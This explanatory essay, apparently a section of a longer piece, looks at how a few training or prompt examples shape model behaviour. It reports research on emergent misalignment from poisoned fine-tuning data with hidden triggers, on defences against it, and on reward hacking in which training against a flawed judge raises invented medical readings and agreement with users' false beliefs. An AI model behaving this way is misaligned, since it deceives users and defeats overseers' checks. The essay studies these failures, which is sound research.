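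The evidence better supports the conclusion that GPT-4o tolerated a good deal of wrong advice when most of the examples were right, much as models tolerate random label errors. This doesn't show that a quarter of the shopkeeper's examples can safely be bad, because the test questions weren't particularly likely to prompt bad behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the bad examples, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code in the mixture, and there was some effect at 5%.

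In another experiment, they trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o behaved well towards someone who was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. If all the bad replies in the shopkeeper's training data concern one supplier's kettles, her model might pass a general test and then treat customers badly whenever they mention a kettle.

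### Repairing a model and protecting it

A small set of safety examples can also undo some damage. Zhang and colleagues' method, DataRx, looks for examples that teach the model something it lacks. For each harmful request in a safety dataset, it uses the model's internal activity to measure how far the model's own answer and the recommended refusal each lean towards refusing, then keeps the examples with the largest gap. When the researchers chose their 1% from BeaverTails this way, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers 13.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without safety examples. With examples chosen from Aegis, the rate was 4.3%.

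Comparing DataRx with random BeaverTails examples, which had a rate of 59.2%, overstates its benefit, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests and the random sample had no such restriction. A fairer comparison is with a method that also used such refusals but spread them evenly across types of harm, which had a rate of 27.9%. Choosing examples by what the model gets wrong therefore seems to help a good deal. Even with DataRx, however, a Mistral model gave unsafe answers to 62.4% of harmful requests, and safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

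Further training on harmless data can hide emergent misalignment from the usual test without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment after training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code could still misbehave after further training on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations if a question contained something resembling code. Mixing in harmless data from the start isn't a complete remedy either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that unrelated chat data reduced misalignment only slightly.

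Developers can also intervene during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using bad examples about code, law, medicine and security. The table shows the results averaged over the four subjects.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
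|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalise departures from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Add an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Tell the model in the training prompts to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Mix in 5% random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Mix in 5% chosen harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Adding an evil direction during training means that the weights don't have to change for the model to produce the bad answers. The developer then removes the direction before people use the model. The instruction to be evil works similarly, because it accounts for the bad answers during training but won't apply later. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling such an instruction can bring the misalignment back, even when they mean the opposite.

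Some defences also prevent useful learning. The penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. Ordinary reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics raised a smaller model's score from 66% to 91%, but when the evil direction was added, the score stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the strength. Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix in about 270 harmless examples, choosing ones that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did.

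That defence left the model as misaligned on the training subject as it would have been without it. Kaczér and colleagues wanted this, because they were designing for companies that let customers fine-tune models for their own purposes. But a model that answers general questions kindly and still cheats customers out of refunds is no use to the shopkeeper, so she has to find the bad replies and remove them.

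### Checking five examples or a thousand

The argument's third premise is that people can supply good examples and keep bad ones out. Suppose the shopkeeper reads carefully, and each reply she approves has a 1% chance of being bad. The average contamination is then 1% however many she approves. If she approves 1,000, about ten will be bad. If she approves five, there is a 95% chance that all of them are good, but a single bad one would make up a fifth of the set.

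She can improve those odds with little effort by having a second person read the five replies. If that person catches nine in ten of the bad ones she missed, the chance of any getting through falls from about 5% to 0.5%. Reading a thousand replies twice would take days. But a second reader helps only with faults that at least one of them can recognise, and two people with the same blind spot may both approve a courteous refusal to pay a refund. A hundred examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, made a model less safe.

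None of these experiments put one bad reply among four good ones, the mistake she is most likely to make. With only five examples in a prompt, she can test for it by leaving out each one in turn and comparing the model's answers to the same complaints. If the answers are kinder without one of the replies, she should read that reply again.

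## Real-world data: where learning from a few examples in the prompt breaks down

A prompt with five faultless replies to complaints can still lead to poor answers if new complaints don't resemble the ones in the examples. Researchers have often tested in-context learning on clean tasks, where every example is correct, one rule covers every case and new cases are much like the examples. The best models now do extremely well on these tasks.

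### Puzzles with a hidden rule

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by François Chollet, comes close to a pure test of few-shot learning. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives a few examples, each showing a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first pair might show a red square in the top row becoming a full red row, and the second a blue square in the middle row becoming a full blue row. Given a green square in the bottom row, the solver should colour that row green. The first pair alone would also fit the rule "make the top row red", but the second pair rules it out.

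ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to collect their own examples by experimenting. The table combines scores from *Results*, the leaderboard of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, with figures reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Test | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
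| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's memory features | 100% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the same basic set-up for all | 70.3% | 81.2% | 49.8% |

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is 100% in the sense that people can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%. The scoring penalises unnecessary actions, so someone can finish a game and still score low. At first the standard was the second-best person's result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let one unlucky early choice dominate a player's score, so the foundation made the standard less sensitive to unusual performances.

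ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, used fewer actions than the median among people who completed the level.

The puzzles have also become cheap to solve. In December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). By the end of July 2026, a small Chinese model scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task, and 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 (ARC Prize, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*). The games cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in total, while human testers received roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

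Memory affected that model's score more than extra reasoning did. With OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. In the basic set-up, where it had to choose which notes to keep, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. A model can evidently work out a rule from a few observations and then fail to retain it.

Some researchers think success on the grid puzzles depends more on vision than on abstract reasoning. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. They trained an ordinary vision network from scratch on ARC data alone, then further on each new puzzle's examples, and it reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. A learner with built-in assumptions about pictures, such as that a shape stays the same wherever it appears, can therefore solve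 many of these puzzles.

This can't be the whole explanation, because language models can solve the puzzles from grids written as text. Rezaee also cites synthetic spatial tasks on which models given text did better than models given the same information as an image. But the objection fits the number game's result that a few examples are enough when the prior suits the task. Chollet's puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as basic ideas about objects and geometry, which people acquire very early. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules, unlike much of the real world. A shop's complaints policy, by contrast, has exceptions, and two experienced employees may disagree about what it requires.

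### The choice and order of examples

In early tests, language models' results depended heavily on which examples went into the prompt. *Beyond Output Matching* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) summarises work from 2021 and 2022 in which the same model's results ranged from almost random guessing to better than the best fine-tuned models, depending on the set of examples.

The order of the examples in a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 four example film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Its accuracy ranged from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93%, depending on the order of those four reviews. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that a good order for one model was not necessarily good for another.

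The transformer's design is part of the cause. As Rezaee explains, a language model attaches a position to each token and lets it draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first ticket in a prompt without reference to the others, but can use the first nine when it processes the tenth. Reordering the tickets changes the calculation even though it adds no information.

The problem persists. *Where to Show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families by moving the whole block of examples to different places in the prompt. Putting it at the start gave the most stable and accurate results, with gains of up to 6 points. Putting it at the end of the user's message changed more than 30% of the answers to factual questions without making them more accurate overall. The effect was largest in small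 models and only slight in the largest ones on complex tasks, so the leading models of late 2026 may be even less sensitive to placement.

A developer can measure which examples help. For a set of examples R and a new case x with a known answer y, Qin and colleagues use

Q(R) = P(y | R, x)

which is the probability that the model gives the right answer after reading that set. They trained a small Llama 2 model to rank sets of examples as a larger one did, and also to imitate the larger model's outputs. Together these raised its score on grade-school mathematics by about a fifth. The shopkeeper could use the same measure without training anything, by trying several sets of five on complaints she has already settled. She needs more than five labelled complaints to do this, however, and a set that does best on a dozen of them may have done so by luck.

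### Frequent labels and recent ones

Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to its bias towards labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining text. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of its answers were negative, so the last label had more influence than the majority label.

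Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. Suppose the shopkeeper's prompt sorts tickets into "delivery" and "faulty goods". She replaces the new ticket with "N/A", which contains no evidence either way, and the model still gives delivery a probability of 80% and faulty goods 20%. For a real ticket, it gives delivery 60% and faulty goods 40%. Dividing the second pair of probabilities by the first gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for delivery and 0.4/0.2 = 2.0 for faulty goods. Scaled to add up to one, these become 27% and 73%, so the corrected answer is faulty goods. In the researchers' tests, the method raised average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points.

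The correction assumes that a ticket with no content should be equally likely to get either label. If four-fifths of the shop's tickets are about deliveries, an 80% starting point is right, and dividing it out makes the answers worse.

Bias towards recent labels also appeared in models built for long prompts. In *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested models on six classification tasks with 28 to 174 possible labels. The models did reasonably well with the shorter lists but struggled with the task that had 174. They also tended to choose labels shown late in the prompt. Those models are two years old, and their successors handle long prompts much better, but the experiment is still closer to a real ticketing system than a choice between positive and negative is.

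### Surface features and wrong labels

A model may also connect the label with an accidental feature of the examples. If the only two tickets marked "urgent" are written in capital letters, a model could treat capitals as the sign of urgency. This is underspecification within a single prompt, because the examples fit both the intended rule and the accidental one. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) created such patterns on purpose in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, for instance by adding a particular word to the examples of one class. Models followed the added feature, and larger models, which are better at finding patterns, did so more than smaller ones.

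How a developer writes out the data can matter as much as its content. Rezaee describes an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues, who asked a model questions about networks of connected points. When they changed only how the text described the connections, accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A shop that exports its order records in a new format could therefore get different answers from the same prompt.

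Early research suggested that wrong labels in a prompt's examples hardly mattered. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels with random ones and found that the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, fell only slightly. The examples mostly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format an answer. The models classified new cases using what they had learned in pretraining.

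That tolerance was partly a limitation of the models. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Small models kept giving the usual answers, while large ones increasingly followed the reversed labels. The strongest models did worse than guessing when scored against the true labels.

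If the shopkeeper's policy differs from other shops', she needs a model that can learn unusual rules, but such a model is also more easily misled by a wrongly labelled ticket. Inconsistent labels can also mislead it. If two employees label similar complaints differently, the model may attribute the difference to something irrelevant, such as the length of the email. These experiments mostly used random or wholly reversed labels on older models, so they don't measure how one wrong label in ten affects a current model.

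### Ten tickets and a rare class

Suppose the shopkeeper wants a model to sort incoming tickets, and that 1% of them report an injury. She draws ten old tickets at random, labels them correctly and puts them in the prompt. The chance that none of them involves an injury is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. There is a 9% chance of exactly one and a 0.4% chance of two or more. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, she would need 299 tickets.

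Adding an injury ticket deliberately is sensible, but it replaces one problem with a smaller one, because injuries now make up a tenth of the examples. The odds of an injury are 1 to 9 in the prompt and 1 to 99 in the stream, so a learner that took the prompt as a fair sample would overestimate the odds of an injury by a factor of 11. The model might then send too many harmless tickets to a manager.

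A missed injury is far worse for the shop than a false alarm, but ordinary accuracy counts both errors equally. The comparison below shows how a model that catches 90% of injuries and wrongly flags 5% of other tickets would handle 1,000 tickets, next to a model that never flags anything.

| | Flags injuries | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries caught, out of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 990 | about 50 | 0 |
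| Accuracy | 95% | 99% |

Only 15% of the 59 flagged tickets would involve an injury, but a manager could read them all in a morning. Anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that misses every injury.

A model can also learn little about other injuries from one injury ticket. If the ticket describes a burn from a kettle, the model still has no example of a rash from a cushion cover or a child who swallowed a button. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning* and found that drawing examples from collections with a few common classes and many rare ones made results worse, whichever method picked the examples. Giving rare classes more weight was not enough, because the few examples of a rare class could be unrepresentative of it. Their method, which also corrected for this, recovered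 some of the lost accuracy.

### When the stream changes

Even a representative set of examples goes out of date. The tickets may change, as when the shop starts selling garden furniture and receives complaints about rust. The rule may also change, as when the returns period goes from 30 days to 60. Old examples about kettles might still help with the furniture complaints, but once the returns period has changed, every example in which the shop refuses a return on day 45 teaches the wrong answer.

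In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tested models on cases drawn from a different distribution from the examples in the prompt. He used formal tasks with definite right answers, so he could control the difference exactly. With many examples, accuracy depended less on the model, the wording of the prompt and how he selected the examples. Accuracy also varied a good deal between formally similar tasks. But the models were relying on regularities in the prompt, so they remained sensitive to changes in the distribution of test cases, especially when they reasoned step by step. Transformers trained on a narrow range of mathematical functions had the same weakness.

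Formal tasks leave out most of the knowledge that would help a language model with a complaint about rust, so they are probably a harder test than the shop's task. In-context learning is also easier to update when a rule changes. The shopkeeper can replace an outdated example in a minute once she notices it, whereas a model trained on thousands of old tickets would need new labels and another round of training.

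### Prompts against specialised models

For many jobs, the alternative to a prompt is a smaller model trained on thousands of labelled cases. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on whether general language models can replace these smaller models for tables, graphs, time series, chemistry and other kinds of data. Language models were competitive when there were only a few labelled cases. The TabLLM method then came closer to gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tables that combines many small decision rules.

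A language model has an advantage when there is very little data because it can use the column headings. If a patient is 80 and smokes, the language model can draw on general information about the risks of age and smoking, while an untrained specialised model has only two numbers. This advantage matters less as labelled cases accumulate.

Some apparent successes may come from memorisation rather than learning from the examples. Bordt and colleagues, whose work Rezaee cites, could not separate the two in certain strong few-shot results on tables, since public datasets often appear in pretraining text. A model won't have memorised a shop's private records, so scores on public tables may overstate how well it would do on them.

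In other cases the language model contributed little. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems built around one. The resulting systems were far smaller, trained and ran up to a thousand times faster, and forecast as well as the originals or better. Rezaee found no evidence that language models can generally replace other methods. Where researchers had directly tested why the two scored equally, the reason was memorised data, extra information given to one side, or computation done outside the language model.

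The review is limited because one person screened the papers and a second rater agreed only moderately with that screening. It also covers many systems that are much weaker than the models at the top of ARC Prize's leaderboard. The last finding matters less to someone who only wants the work done. If a language model writes a program that trains a good classifier, the shopkeeper still gets her tickets sorted without few-shot learning.

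A specialist model can still benefit from a prior. TabPFN, which learned its prior from synthetic tables, reads a small labelled table and predicts new rows without using language. Rezaee treats TabPFN, rather than an untrained network, as the strong baseline that language models should beat.

Medical records provided an early example of specialist models outperforming general ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 models, ranging from 220 million to 175 billion weights, on three tasks using clinical text. Small models trained on medical notes and then fine-tuned did substantially better than every attempt at in-context learning, even when there were few labelled cases for fine-tuning. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and unfinished sentences that are rare in public text, so a general model's prior suited them badly.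 Today's general models have far more medical knowledge, so the 2023 results don't show how large the gap is now.

More recent evidence on everyday classification is mixed. Lu and Smith's AI labels, for instance, were almost as good as trusted ones for film reviews but much worse for political manifestos. Most people know what makes a review favourable, but specialists defined the manifesto categories in a codebook. A shop's ticket categories could be of either kind, since "late parcel" means the same everywhere but each shop decides what counts as a "goodwill case".

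### Hundreds of examples, or none

Models can now read very long prompts, so a developer can supply hundreds or thousands of examples without training the model further. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, and results improved on a wide range of tasks. In one test they swapped the labels of financial news items, so the model had to go against the usual meanings of words such as "positive". A few examples were not enough to override those meanings, but with many examples the model's accuracy came close to its accuracy with the normal labels.

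More examples can therefore make up for an unsuitable prior when a rule is peculiar to one shop, but they don't remove every other problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that an order of examples that worked well for one branch of mathematics could work badly for another, even in long prompts, and that scores on some tasks fell after a certain number of examples.

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit on a task much like sorting tickets. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, classified software requirements from two real collections. Some models got worse when the prompt contained too many examples from the field, and the best number differed between models. The researchers beat the previous best result by 1% by choosing examples worded like the requirement being classified, keeping the classes balanced and stopping at the right number.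 A prompt can therefore match a specialist on such a task, but finding the right number of examples required labelled data for testing.

Long prompts are also harder to check. If the shopkeeper uses 299 random tickets and mislabels 1% of them, she should expect about three injury tickets and about three wrong labels.

At the other extreme, recent models often need no examples. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) warns that examples in the prompt consistently made the reasoning model's performance worse, and advises users to describe the problem and the required format instead. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models worked solutions to mathematics problems, including some written by stronger models. Scores were no better than with a plain instruction to reason step by step. The models largely ignored the solutions, which mainly affected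 the format of their answers. GPT-3 had needed examples partly to learn that LAMBADA required a single word, but a model trained to follow instructions can be told this in the prompt.

Instructions work better than examples in mathematics because the model already knows what counts as a correct answer. The shopkeeper can also state some of her rules plainly. "Send any ticket that mentions an injury to a manager" applies to kettles, cushion covers and buttons, regardless of which ten tickets she happened to draw. She can then use her examples for what she finds hard to put into words, such as how apologetic a reply should be when the customer is partly to blame.

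## Amplification: turning a few examples into a large training signal

The shopkeeper could score a few hundred replies herself, but reinforcement learning may need a hundred thousand scores. One compromise is to use her few examples to generate far more training material than she could produce. A model can learn to score replies as she would, or it can write thousands of new examples like hers. A robot can also practise a task after seeing it done once, using the demonstration as a starting point. All three methods give the few examples much more influence, including any mistakes or gaps in them.

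### A judge built from expert opinions

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how well a cheap judge can stand in for a scarce expert. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for an AI safety research proposal. Stronger Claude models served as the experts, and they wrote a long critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The judge was based on the same model as the one being trained.

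To find the full gain, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on roughly 100,000 expert scores. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the research plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

share recovered = (score with cheaper method − starting score) / (score with full expert training − starting score)

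A method that recovers 35% of the gain on stories therefore raises the score by about 14 points.

| Judge | Qwen, stories | Haiku, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric written from expert critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert opinions | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a smaller set of critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
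| Fine-tuned on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A strong model wrote each rubric, a detailed set of scoring instructions, by comparing only ten expert critiques with the judge's own. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged their scores. After every 50 training steps, they asked the expert to score 100 new pieces, and wrote new rubrics if its scores had fallen. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert opinions in the story experiment were used to choose rubrics and make these checks. For Haiku, this process did no better than giving the judge the expert's instructions.

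Fine-tuning the judge worked better, but it needed thousands of critiques to start with. Fine-tuning on a small number made the judge agree with the expert less than before. The written criticism also mattered. A judge trained only to predict scores became unreliable within 200 training steps, even with as much data as the larger set, while one trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. The shopkeeper would do better to explain what is wrong with a reply than to give it six out of ten. However, Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may be harder to imitate than a model.

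*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a judge that needs far fewer examples and no fine-tuning. The researchers show a model responses, ask whether each meets a criterion, and supply the right answers. They record the activity of the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, and average it over the examples. They then search for the heads whose averages are most useful for judging. When the model judges a new response, they replace the selected heads' activity with these averages and use the probability that it answers "Yes" as the score.

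The researchers tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and guessing gives 50%. It scored 72.0% with no examples and 74.6% with eight in the prompt. The new method scored 76.1% with 12 examples, 76.9% with 80 and 77.2% with 130, so the first dozen provided most of the improvement. Examples helped far more with the model's bias towards longer responses. When the wrong response was the longer one, accuracy rose from 1.4% without examples to 78.4% with 80. The researchers expect the method to work less well for broad subjects such as mathematics, which a few examples can't represent. They tested the judge only on ready-made responses, and a judge that gets nearly a quarter of its choices wrong could be a poor guide for training.

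### Growing a dataset from seeds

A model can also write new training examples from a few seed examples. Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT Your Dataset*, turned 8 or 32 handmade examples into 25,000. Each seed had a passage of text, a question or instruction about it, and an answer. A program searched 383 million documents for the ones most similar to the seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model then used three randomly chosen seeds as a pattern to turn each retrieved document into a new example, and the program removed near-duplicates.

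A model fine-tuned on the resulting 25,000 examples answered 80.4% of biology questions correctly, compared with 65.7% when fine-tuned on the 32 seeds alone. Starting from 8 seeds instead of 32 lowered the biology score by about 5.5 points but changed the scores on three other tasks by less than a point.

One bad seed can affect a large share of the new data. If one of eight seeds is bad, it will appear in three-eighths of the prompts, or about 9,400 of 25,000. With 32 seeds, it will appear in about 2,300.

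The harm from a mistake in the seeds depends on where the new answers come from. When Ziegler and colleagues used unchecked seeds written by a model, scores on commonsense and medical questions changed by about a point. Scores for summaries differed by 9 points, though the difference shrank as the dataset grew. Seeds have limited influence in this method because the facts come from retrieved documents. Two other methods, Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, have a model write examples without such documents, and their results varied more than twice as much with the source of the seeds. But unchecked seeds aren't necessarily wrong, so these results don't show what happens when every seed contains the same mistake.

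*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found that a seed's quality or difficulty was only weakly related to that of the example generated from it. But the typical scores of a seed set were closely related to those of the dataset generated from it. A poor set of seeds is therefore likely to produce a poor dataset, even if the model doesn't copy any particular mistake.

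Generating more data doesn't fill gaps in the seeds either. *RXSynth* (2026) describes a collection of synthetic Java code with common kinds of bugs. The generator simplified longer seed programs, and kinds of code missing from the seeds remained poorly represented no matter how much code it produced. If none of the shopkeeper's seeds mentions an injury, very few of the 25,000 new complaints may mention one.

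Growing a dataset can make it worse. Ziegler and colleagues compared the recipes in their synthetic datasets with ones that a small model wrote for the same requests. Another model preferred the dataset's recipe about 40% of the time when the dataset had 100 or 500 examples, but 30% when it had 25,000, apparently because the program had begun to run out of closely matching documents. Models trained on the larger sets also wrote worse recipes.

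### Practice that starts from a demonstration

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on a single demonstration of each new task, such as putting a mug in a microwave. The robot then usually went to the right object and attempted the right steps, but often failed to grip or align things properly. They next froze this model and used trial and error to train a small network to adjust its movements, with a reward only for completing the task. Because most early attempts failed, they replayed the rare successes more often during training.

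On ten simulated tasks, the success rate was 0% before the demonstration, 33.5% after fine-tuning on it, and 91.2% after practice. Without the demonstration, the success rate stayed at 0% with practice alone, because the robot never earned a reward. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem fails for the same reason when the model never solves the problem. In a second set of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 22.2% to 89.3%, excluding one task on which every method scored 0%. On two tasks with real robot arms, the average rose from 33.5% to 73.5%, measured over 15 attempts at each task. The harder task took five to six hours of practice.

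Practice taught the robot new movements, but these were corrections to a way of doing the task that it had already seen. At one critical moment in a simulated task, the movement that worked was far outside the range the fine-tuned model produced. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects in five of the tasks, the success rate fell from 88.7% to 0%. Changing an object's shape in four other tasks lowered it from 92.5% to 29.0%, and most of the remaining successes came from a single task, moving a bowl into a drawer. Practising from gradually more varied starting positions made the robot nearly as good at handling large changes of position as a model trained on 50 demonstrations, but it still couldn't learn new grips or strategies this way.

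*EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied how many demonstrations such practice needs and how good they have to be. The demonstrations came from scripts that a language model wrote, and these scripts completed the tasks only 9% to 66% of the time. *EXPERTGEN* used the demonstrations to train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements. It then used reinforcement learning to choose the noise, without changing the diffusion model, so the robot's movements stayed close to the demonstrations. This raised the success rate from 0.5% to 80.7% on the task of putting an object in a closed drawer. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations did not exceed 1.5% on any of the eight tasks.

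On four of these tasks, about 200 demonstrations worked almost as well as 1,000, but with 50 the average success rate fell to 58.2%. The range of starting positions in the demonstrations also mattered. When every demonstration of lifting a banana started with the banana on the left half of the table, the robot's overall success rate after practice was 76.8%, compared with nearly 100% when the demonstrations covered the whole table. For a stacking task on which the scripts had led to only 67% success, Xu and colleagues used software to expand six human demonstrations into 1,000 and got substantially better results.

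Poor demonstrations were good enough because the simulator could check whether the robot had lifted the banana. Nothing comparable can check whether a reply to a customer is considerate, so the shopkeeper would need a judge built from her examples.

### How training magnifies a judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning strengthens both good answers and answers that a judge overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The judge scores the bad answer highest, but it ranks the two common answers correctly, so it will probably pass a quick check.

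Under a standard idealisation of this kind of training, an answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × judge's score)

where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. Applied to the three answers, this gives:

| Strength of training, β | How often the model gives the bad answer | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
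| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Stronger training replaces good answers with bad ones while the judge's average score keeps rising slightly. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Ye and Benton saw over-optimisation within a few hundred training steps when the judge had only the expert's instructions, though the exact point varied between runs. Rubrics delayed it, but judges with five complete expert critiques in the prompt failed sooner than judges with rubrics. Once a model had learned to exploit its judge, Ye and Benton found the behaviour hard to reverse.

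Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given number of examples can support. Their judge learns from M comparisons, each showing which of two answers is better. K measures how far training has moved the model from its original behaviour. The largest possible improvement is then roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

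K should therefore grow only about as fast as log M, since with further training the model may exploit the judge's errors. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 doubles log M, so the model can move about twice as far, but the possible improvement grows by only about 41%. A small set of comparisons can provide a good part of the benefit, as long as training stops early.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a large model. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best improvement, though for the smallest judges, log M without the square root fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted ready-made answers rather than training a model, so the exact limits could differ in practice.

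### Finding the judge's mistakes

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored the notes rewarded them for being complete, which included reporting vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented readings. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented readings.

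The researchers showed a stronger model eight notes with more reliable scores and had it rewrite the judge's instructions. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented readings rose to 19.8% when the eight came from the original model's ordinary output, and fell to 1.0% when they came from a method called envelope sampling. Eight ordinary notes have only about a 12% chance of including at least one such note, so the instructions based on them probably didn't address the problem.

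Envelope sampling looks for the answers that training is likely to favour. It draws answers from a trial model trained against the uncorrected judge, keeping the rarer ones more often. In a second experiment, the judge rewarded agreement with users' false beliefs, and training against it raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. When the researchers corrected the judge with 256 ordinary samples, the rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope samples it was 2.1%.

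Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing examples on which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert. But they chose from about 100 outputs of the current model, which may have included few of the mistakes that later training would exploit. Dandapanthula and colleagues also used a model in place of physicians to score the medical notes, so their figures depend on how well that model detects invented readings.

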